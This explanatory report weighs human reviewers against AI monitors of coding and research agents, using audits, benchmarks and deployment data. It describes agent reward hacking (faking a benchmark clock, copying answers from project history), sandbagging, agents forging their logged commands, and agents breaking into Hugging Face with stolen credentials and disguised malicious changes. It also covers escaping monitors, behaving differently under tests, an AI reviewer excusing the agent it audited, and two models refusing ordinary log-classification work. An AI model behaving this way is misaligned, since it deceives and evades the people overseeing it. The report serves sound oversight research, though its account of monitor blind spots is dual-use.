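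An earlier study of nine existing research projects, *Research sabotage in ML codebases*, found a similar ranking. The best AI auditor scored 77% on the same kind of comparison, and people with AI help scored 68%. These people identified the sabotage about as often as the best AI, but their score was lower partly because some were habitually more suspicious than others. Suppose one auditor gives honest projects a 60% chance of sabotage and sabotaged ones 80%, while another gives 20% and 40%. Each auditor separates the two kinds perfectly. But if we pool their ratings, the second auditor's sabotaged projects look safer than the first auditor's honest ones, and the score falls from 100% to 75%. A developer who compares flags from several reviewers should therefore adjust for each reviewer's usual level of suspicion.

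People and AI also found partly different flaws. In the study by Shenoy and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol fully identified two flaws that no person had identified even partly, and people fully identified one that every AI had missed entirely. With half credit for partial answers, pooling the three to six human audits of each project raised people's average identification score from 22% to 47%, and pooling two audits by Fable 5.1 raised its score from 37% to 45%. The pooled scores would hold only if someone could pick out the correct diagnosis from all the wrong ones, which no one tested. Thirteen of the 33 flaws were never fully identified by any person or AI.

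A person was much more useful in Anthropic's audit than here. In that audit, a transcript in which a model disabled a safety monitor was convincing on first reading. Research projects are harder to judge because honest ones also contain bugs and questionable choices. One of the researchers behind the earlier study commented that it was often easy to find suspicious things but hard to tell whether they were deliberate. A person who reads the most suspicious parts of an honest project may just become more suspicious of it.

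### Testing monitors against human labels

Most of these staged audits end in a verdict on a whole model or project. To measure how well monitors judge single runs, researchers need many transcripts with known answers. In October 2025, METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, published such a collection, *MALT*, with 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on software and research tasks. Its main groups are listed below.

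| Behaviour | Transcripts | Basis for the label |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted cheating | 103 | Human review |
| Sandbagging and similar behaviour, on instruction | 1,505 | The instruction, plus human review |
| Benign, reviewed | 1,014 | Human review |
| Presumed benign | 8,229 | No sign of misbehaviour, but no full review |

METR calls the cheating "reward hacking". In one case, an agent whose task was to speed up a training script submitted the original model as its result instead of training anything. To get examples of sandbagging, METR instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform. A second model then edited Claude's reasoning to remove any mention of the instruction.

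METR had AI monitors score each run from 0 to 10 and tested them on the transcripts that people had reviewed. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the cheating and 78% of the sandbagging. METR chose 5% because its staff could check roughly that many false alarms during an evaluation.

Hiding the agent's reasoning from monitors made them noticeably worse at detecting sandbagging but made little difference to how well they detected cheating. An agent that cheats usually leaves evidence in its code, whereas one that pretends to be confused may produce the same output as a weaker model. Many of the sandbagging agents also stated their plans in their reasoning, so real sandbagging may be much harder to catch.

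A year later, Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated the tests with GPT-5, GPT-5 nano and three newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest monitors caught nearly all the cheating and about 80% of the sandbagging. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to classify the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have avoided the refusals, but they kept METR's wording so the results would be comparable.

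The improvement in catching cheating may have little to do with newer models. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports that GPT-5 caught 98% of the cheating in the rerun, but GPT-5 had also been the best monitor in METR's tests. The two tests may have used different cases, because METR released only about two thirds of its transcripts to the public. The full set had only about a hundred examples of cheating, so a difference in cases could change the catch rate considerably. Catch rates for sandbagging, which OpenTools gives as 71% to 81%, had hardly changed since METR's tests.

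### What the monitors missed, and what people would have to read

Some of the misses were basic. One agent, asked to make a program run faster, changed the clock that the scoring software used so that the program seemed to take a thousandth of its real time. OpenAI's o4-mini, acting as the monitor, gave the run a suspicion score of 0 and wrote that the agent hadn't tampered with any timers. A reviewer who read that explanation instead of the code would probably have passed the run too. In a real evaluation, METR's monitors also missed several obvious cases of cheating that its staff discovered by other methods.

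Monitors also rarely gave scores between the extremes of 0 and 10. This makes a threshold difficult to adjust, because lowering it from 8 to 4 changes almost nothing. It also means that routing by confidence would send few uncertain cases to people. GPT-5 used the scale better than the other monitors.

Reviewers' workload depends on the number of false alarms. OpenTools reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches in the rerun, so only 40% of flags would be correct. At a 5% false-alarm rate, that ratio holds only if 3% to 4% of all runs are bad. If misbehaviour were rarer, an even smaller share of flags would be correct. Checking those 5,000 flags at five minutes each would take one reviewer more than 400 hours.

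Hall and Thompson conclude that the monitors they tested aren't a feasible way to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. An estimate can tolerate false alarms because the developer can correct for them. If c is the monitor's catch rate and f its false-alarm rate, then

share of runs that are bad = (share flagged − f) / (c − f).

If a monitor catches 90% of bad runs, falsely flags 5% of good ones, and flags 8% of all runs, then about 3.5% of runs are bad. To estimate this share, people don't have to read every flag. They only need to label a sample of runs to measure the monitor's catch rate and false-alarm rate. The sample has to resemble the real runs, and when bad runs are very rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate can make the estimate badly wrong.

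### Why these tests can't show that people are worse

METR's tests and the rerun both use human labels as the correct answers, so no monitor can score higher than the reviewers. The tests measure how well AI reproduces careful human judgment, but they can't show whether people or AI are better at detecting misbehaviour.

The sandbagging cases are a partial exception, because METR knew which models it had instructed to underperform. It could have given those transcripts to new reviewers who didn't know about the instruction and compared their verdicts with the monitors'. The published results don't include such a comparison.

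METR estimates that about 6% of the transcripts it presumed benign have the wrong label. That would be roughly 490 runs, nearly five times the number of confirmed cases of unprompted cheating, although many may contain only minor misbehaviour. METR left the unreviewed runs out of its monitor tests.

The labels also depend on how METR looked for misbehaviour. Its staff searched for suspicious words such as "exploit" and "hack", checked unusual scores, and had AI models sort some of the transcripts. Any kind of misbehaviour that these methods missed would be absent from the labelled cases, however common it was. A 98% catch rate on this collection therefore applies only to kinds of cheating that people already knew how to find.

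### Noticing a kind nobody has listed

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a tool meant to help people find misbehaviour without telling the software what to look for. The tool compares groups of transcripts, such as those from different models on the same test, and shows a person which behaviours are unusually common in one group.

Hodoscope first splits each transcript into single actions. An AI model writes a two-line description of each action and its apparent purpose, leaving out details of the particular project. The software then places the descriptions on a map, with similar ones close together. For each point on the map, it calculates

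distinctiveness = density of this group's actions − average density of the other groups' actions.

Areas where the result is high appear in red. A person clicks on a few actions there, reads what the agent did, and decides whether it was legitimate. The software doesn't classify behaviour as good or bad, because a distinctive action may only mean that one model debugs differently.

Zhong and colleagues used the tool on Commit0, a test in which agents rewrite code that its designers removed from a software library. One red area, for a model called MiniMax-M2.5, contained commands for browsing the project's history, where the designers had left the old versions. The model was copying the missing code from them. With this loophole closed, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each.

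The researchers also showed an AI judge, Claude Opus 4.6, a command of this kind from another coding test, SWE-bench. The judge described it as "a routine investigation step". When the researchers explained how agents had used such commands to copy answers, the judge identified the problem immediately.

This is a single example, and the AI judge was at a disadvantage. The researchers had a map showing that one model did this far more often than others. Programmers look at a project's history all the time, so a person who saw only that command might also have found it harmless. An AI judge with the same map might have become suspicious too, but the researchers didn't test that. They found the trick on Commit0, where nobody had looked for it, but people had already reported it on SWE-bench.

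Zhong and colleagues needed under ten minutes to find the misbehaviour in each of their three case studies and looked at no more than 12 actions. They also measured how many actions a reviewer would have to open before reaching the first bad one.

| Test | Share of actions that were bad | With Hodoscope | In random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 17.3% | 1 | 6 |
| SWE-bench | 3.3% | 3 | 29 |
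| ImpossibleBench | 1.1% | 4 | 91 |

(ImpossibleBench consists of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating.) The measure records only when a bad action comes up, using a fixed rule to identify it. It doesn't test whether a reviewer would realise that the action was bad. In the case studies, only the tool's designers used it. A fair test of human judgment would give outside reviewers and AI judges the same actions, without telling either group about the flaw.

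Hodoscope works best on behaviour that looks ordinary in any one transcript but becomes suspicious when a model repeats it. Anthropic's saboteurs were the opposite case: a few transcripts were damning but didn't stand out in the overall pattern. An agent that sabotages a single run probably wouldn't form a visible cluster on Hodoscope's map, as Zhong and colleagues acknowledge. The tool also loses much of its advantage if every model misbehaves in the same way, because it depends on differences between groups.

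Some evidence suggests that people are no better than AI at noticing new kinds of misbehaviour. Shenoy and colleagues gave their auditors only a broad definition of sabotage with a few general examples, and no list of flaws to look for. The best AI auditors still identified more flaws than the average person with AI help. However, both the people and the AI auditors knew that half the projects contained sabotage. In ordinary use, a monitor with a list of known problems may never be asked whether anything about the run is wrong, though a developer could add that question.

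When people discover a new kind of misbehaviour, describing it to an AI monitor can improve the monitor or make it worse. Zhong and colleagues added six examples from ImpossibleBench to the instructions of several AI monitors. At a 5% false-alarm rate, GPT-4.1's catch rate rose from 36% to 44%, but GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 86% to 58%. The researchers suggest that the examples may have made GPT-5.4-mini focus on those particular tricks at the expense of its broader reasoning. A developer who adds a new example to a monitor's instructions therefore needs to test again for the kinds of cheating that the monitor used to catch.

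## What monitoring in use has shown

Developers rarely learn what their monitors and reviewers miss in real traffic, so most published results from monitoring in use contain more information about reviewers' workload than about the share of misbehavior caught.

### OpenAI's internal coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its employees use. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads everything the agent saw and did, along with the agent's written reasoning. It flags actions that depart from what the user wanted or that break company policy, according to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*. OpenAI said the more severe flags go to people within 30 minutes.

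IT Brief UK reports that the system covered tens of millions of trajectories in its first five months. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare cases such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations reached the moderate level and went to OpenAI's safety and security teams, though many of these came from staff testing the system.

A thousand alerts in five months is about 46 a week, close to the 50 trajectories a week that were reaching manual review at Anthropic by August. If there were 20 million trajectories in total, people saw one in 20,000. If reviewers couldn't tell which alerts were deliberate tests, the tests may have helped keep them attentive, as planted guns do for baggage screeners.

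OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported through other channels, as well as some that nobody had reported. Adding the employees' reports to the monitor's flags would therefore not have caught any more cases. But these employees were not acting as reviewers. Someone using a coding agent wants working code and may never open the list of commands the agent ran. A trained reviewer would read the whole session looking for misbehaviour, and OpenAI's comparison doesn't show how many cases missed by the monitor such a reviewer would find.

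The comparison is also weak evidence of the monitor's catch rate, because employees report the misbehaviour they happen to notice, which is probably also the easiest for a monitor to detect. If their reports were a random sample of all misbehaviour, 30 reports that the monitor had also flagged would be good evidence of a catch rate above 90%. But suppose agents misbehave in 100 sessions, obviously in 40 and subtly in 60. The monitor flags all 40 obvious cases and 10 subtle ones, and employees report 8 of the obvious ones. The monitor has then flagged every case that employees reported, but only half of all the cases.

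### What has changed since March

A monitor can't flag sessions it never receives. OpenAI said in March that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. In July and August, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system from inside the company. One of their main questions was how much agent activity OpenAI monitors (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports their estimates. About 99.2% of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring. For agents that employees ran on the company's stronger models through its general programming interface, the estimate was only 75% to 94%, with a lot of uncertainty in both directions.

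If misbehaviour is equally common in monitored and unmonitored traffic,

overall catch rate = share of traffic monitored × catch rate on monitored traffic.

A monitor that catches 90% of the misbehavior in what it reads would catch about 89% of all misbehavior at 99.2% coverage, but only about 68% at 75%. Human reviewers who open only flagged cases can't recover any of that loss.

By late October, OpenAI had put more automated steps in front of its reviewers. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four layers before the human response: probes that read a model's internal activity, a model that reviews transcripts, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. These filters spare people many false alarms, but each may also drop real cases. If each layer passed on 95% of the real cases it received, people would see only about 81% of them. The page also mentions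 audits of current internal traffic, which could uncover missed cases if the auditors pick some at random instead of checking only flagged ones.

OpenAI has also begun publishing individual cases. In September, it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. In one published case, which Rein (2026) links to in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, an agent found a way to contact an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that. The reviewer may have needed the time to understand what the agent was doing. Requiring a reviewer to confirm a flag before anyone acts on it can lower the false-alarm rate, but it can also give the agent longer to do damage.

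### People and AI investigating an attack together

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a piece of software using one specified flaw. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents given them looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. About 1,200 agents found one another on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

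Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) explains how they divided the work with AI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 100 hours to read a transcript of two million tokens, and around 65 working years to read 1,300 of that length. The investigators instead used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, often in large teams, which cost about $400,000 in model use.

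These analysis agents searched for patterns and picked out a few passages for people to read. The investigators checked as much of the analysis as they could, but it ran to well over a thousand pages and often didn't highlight the most important findings. Single passages were hard to interpret without a lot of context. For many episodes in their report, the investigators couldn't read enough of the transcript to confirm what had happened and had to rely on the AI's summary.

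The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one episode, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private code at Hugging Face and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the episode, it made the error worse by replying that the first might have made the behaviour sound *too* concerning, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

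The choice of GPT-5.6 Sol as the reader may have contributed, because it was one of the two models behind the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but they couldn't rule this out and doubted they would have noticed.

People corrected some of the AI's mistakes. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data when drafting a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators took some time to notice these errors and expect that others remain. They also questioned how OpenAI had selected the transcripts. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which it found by searching for signs of the break-in, and later supplied 1,196, which it found by searching for use of the message board. People can usefully check whether the evidence is complete, which a monitor that only scores the transcripts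 it receives doesn't do.

Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI's errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible in six days without AI. The AI helped the investigators, but nobody compared the finished report with one that the analysis agents had produced unaided, so it is unknown whether people and AI together were more accurate than AI alone.

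Some transcripts were inaccurate because agents had learned to run one command while the record showed another. An AI search found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, and the investigators know of several cases that it missed. The fakes they found were small and obvious. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST". The agents that gave a reason said they wanted to fool the scorer, not people. But a more skilful forgery would mislead both a human reviewer and an AI monitor if they read the same log. Rein argues that developers should treat transcripts as untrusted and protect the systems that record them as carefully as any other critical security system.

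### Asking users to approve each action

Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the commands it asked to run, according to a March figure from Anthropic cited by Flowhat blog (2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from August, puts the figure at 97%. Anthropic thinks many users approve requests by reflex, and in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* it calls this approval fatigue, a form of the alert fatigue found in screening.

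People who approve most requests may still be reviewing them carefully, because most requests are harmless. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are dangerous. An attentive user rejects 90 of those and 210 harmless ones. A careless user rejects 3% of requests at random, which stops about 3 dangerous ones and 297 harmless ones. Both users approve 97% of requests. The rise in approvals from 93% to 97% could likewise have come from users paying less attention, from agents asking for fewer unwise things, or from a change in who uses the product.

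Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they don't approve everything. But a user may reject a plan because it isn't what they wanted, not because it seems unsafe. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips approval requests, which is clearer evidence that people find the requests a burden.

A company can measure reviewers' attention directly only by planting dangerous requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic also tested the same commands on its "auto mode" classifier, an AI monitor that blocks risky actions before they happen. The counts in the table are calculated from Anthropic's figures.

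| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89.0%. If a flag from either were enough, the two together would have caught 943, or 89.6%. If their errors had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They caught 6, so those commands seem to have been harder than average for people too.

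This is one of the few direct comparisons of people, a monitoring classifier and the two combined on the same dangerous actions. The people caught almost nothing that the classifier missed. They also became less careful, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The study is limited evidence about human reviewers in general. The testers' main job was to write code, and a person whose only job is to look for sabotage may do much better. They also worked in a test environment where a mistake would have no consequences for them. Anthropic doesn't give a false-alarm rate for the testers or the classifier, and a classifier that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053. Because the testers and the classifier judged separately, the study also doesn't show what people would do with a command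 that the classifier had already marked as dangerous.

Anthropic's data from real use suggest the same thing but are harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety pipeline flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so if the pipeline flagged harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, auto mode would look safer than it was.

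People contributed more by attacking the classifier than by approving commands one at a time. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions and showed Anthropic the ones the classifier missed. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves. The study doesn't contradict that advice, because someone checking one important change may read it far more carefully than their fiftieth request of the day.

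### Will staged results hold in use?

The staged tests in earlier sections used particular models at particular times. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well we can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI has tracked monitorability in its tests of unreleased models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that some of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening faster than they had expected.

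*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), published on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarises findings that newer models can solve much harder problems than older ones without writing out their working. They are also better at leaving a subject out of their reasoning when told to, though they can't do this reliably in very long passages. In a simulation, they escaped more often from a restricted environment without alerting a monitor that read only their actions.

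If agents write down less of what they are planning, human reviewers and AI monitors lose the same evidence. Xu and colleagues' deception tests left out the agent's reasoning, but tests that include it may overstate how well either would do against a newer agent. Such tests may also overstate how much reviewers and monitors would add to each other, since both are likely to miss cases that leave few traces.

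The break-even point for an escalation reviewer would also change. If a harder-to-monitor agent lowered the monitor's catch rates in the earlier example from 90% to 80% at the loose threshold and from 60% to 40% at the strict one, at the same false-alarm rates, the reviewer would need to uphold only half of true flags instead of two thirds. That would make reviewers more worthwhile if their judgment held up, but it might not, because they would be reading the same thinner transcripts as the monitor. A developer would have to measure both the monitor and the reviewers again for each new generation of agents.

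AISI's researchers told the models to escape or to hide part of their reasoning, and left out the attempts that models refused to make, so the results don't show that agents are already evading monitors in ordinary work. The researchers don't estimate how often such behaviour occurs in real use. The monitor in the escape test was weaker than one like OpenAI's, which also reads the agent's reasoning, but it still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a developer who sends the most elaborate-looking cases to human reviewers may be sending the ones the monitor is most likely to catch without them.

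Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, a model that notices a test may give the answers its evaluators expect. This matters most for tests of whether a model will misbehave at all. It matters less for a monitor's catch rate on planted sabotage, because the researchers have told the agent to misbehave. Even so, an agent that knows it is in a test may hide its sabotage more or less carefully than it would outside one. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring during internal use and adversarial audits alongside fixed tests.

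### What an operator would have to record

A company that runs a monitor with human reviewers could find out from its own traffic whether the reviewers help. It would need to keep four kinds of records for each case.

| Record | What the operator can calculate with it |
|---|---|
| The monitor's score, saved before anyone reviews the case | What the monitor alone would have caught at any threshold |
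| The reviewer's verdict, the time it took, and whether the reviewer could see the score | How many true and false flags reviewers uphold, and at what cost |
| How the case came to be reviewed, and how likely it was to be chosen | Estimates for all traffic, not only the reviewed cases |
| What later turned out to be true, and how anyone found out | Which of the two was right |

The saved score has to be a number, not just a yes or no. Suppose the monitor flags 300 of 100,000 trajectories, and later investigation shows that 60 of them involved actual misbehavior. The reviewers had upheld 50 of those 60 flags and 12 of the 240 false alarms. With the saved scores, the operator can find the threshold at which the monitor alone would also have raised 12 false alarms. If the monitor would have caught 40 bad cases at that threshold, the reviewers added 10. If it would have caught 55, the operator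 would have done better to raise the threshold and not use reviewers.

To make this comparison, the operator needs to find out the truth about only the flagged cases, but about all 300 of them, including the 10 real ones that the reviewers dismissed. The investigators shouldn't know what the reviewers decided. The operator could also hide the monitor's score from reviewers on a random half of the cases to test whether seeing it makes their verdicts better or worse.

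To find out how much the monitor and reviewers miss together, the operator has to look at cases that nobody flagged. Suppose investigators read a random 1,000 of the 99,700 unflagged trajectories and find one bad case. That suggests about 100 bad cases among all the unflagged trajectories, so the monitor's estimated catch rate is 60 out of 160, or 38%. But with only one case found, the true number of missed cases could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to about 550, and the catch rate anywhere from 10% to 96%.

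Narrowing that range by reading more randomly chosen cases would take a long time. To be reasonably sure that fewer than one in 10,000 unflagged cases is bad, investigators would have to read about 30,000 and find no bad ones. At five minutes each, that would take 2,500 hours. They would also have to recognise every bad case they read. They can test how often they do by planting known bad cases among the ones they review.

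An operator can get more from the same hours of review by sampling some cases more heavily, such as cases scored just below the threshold or cases where the agent had access to something dangerous. If the operator records each case's chance of selection, it can correct for the uneven sampling afterwards. Every case still needs some chance of selection, even those the monitor scored as completely harmless.
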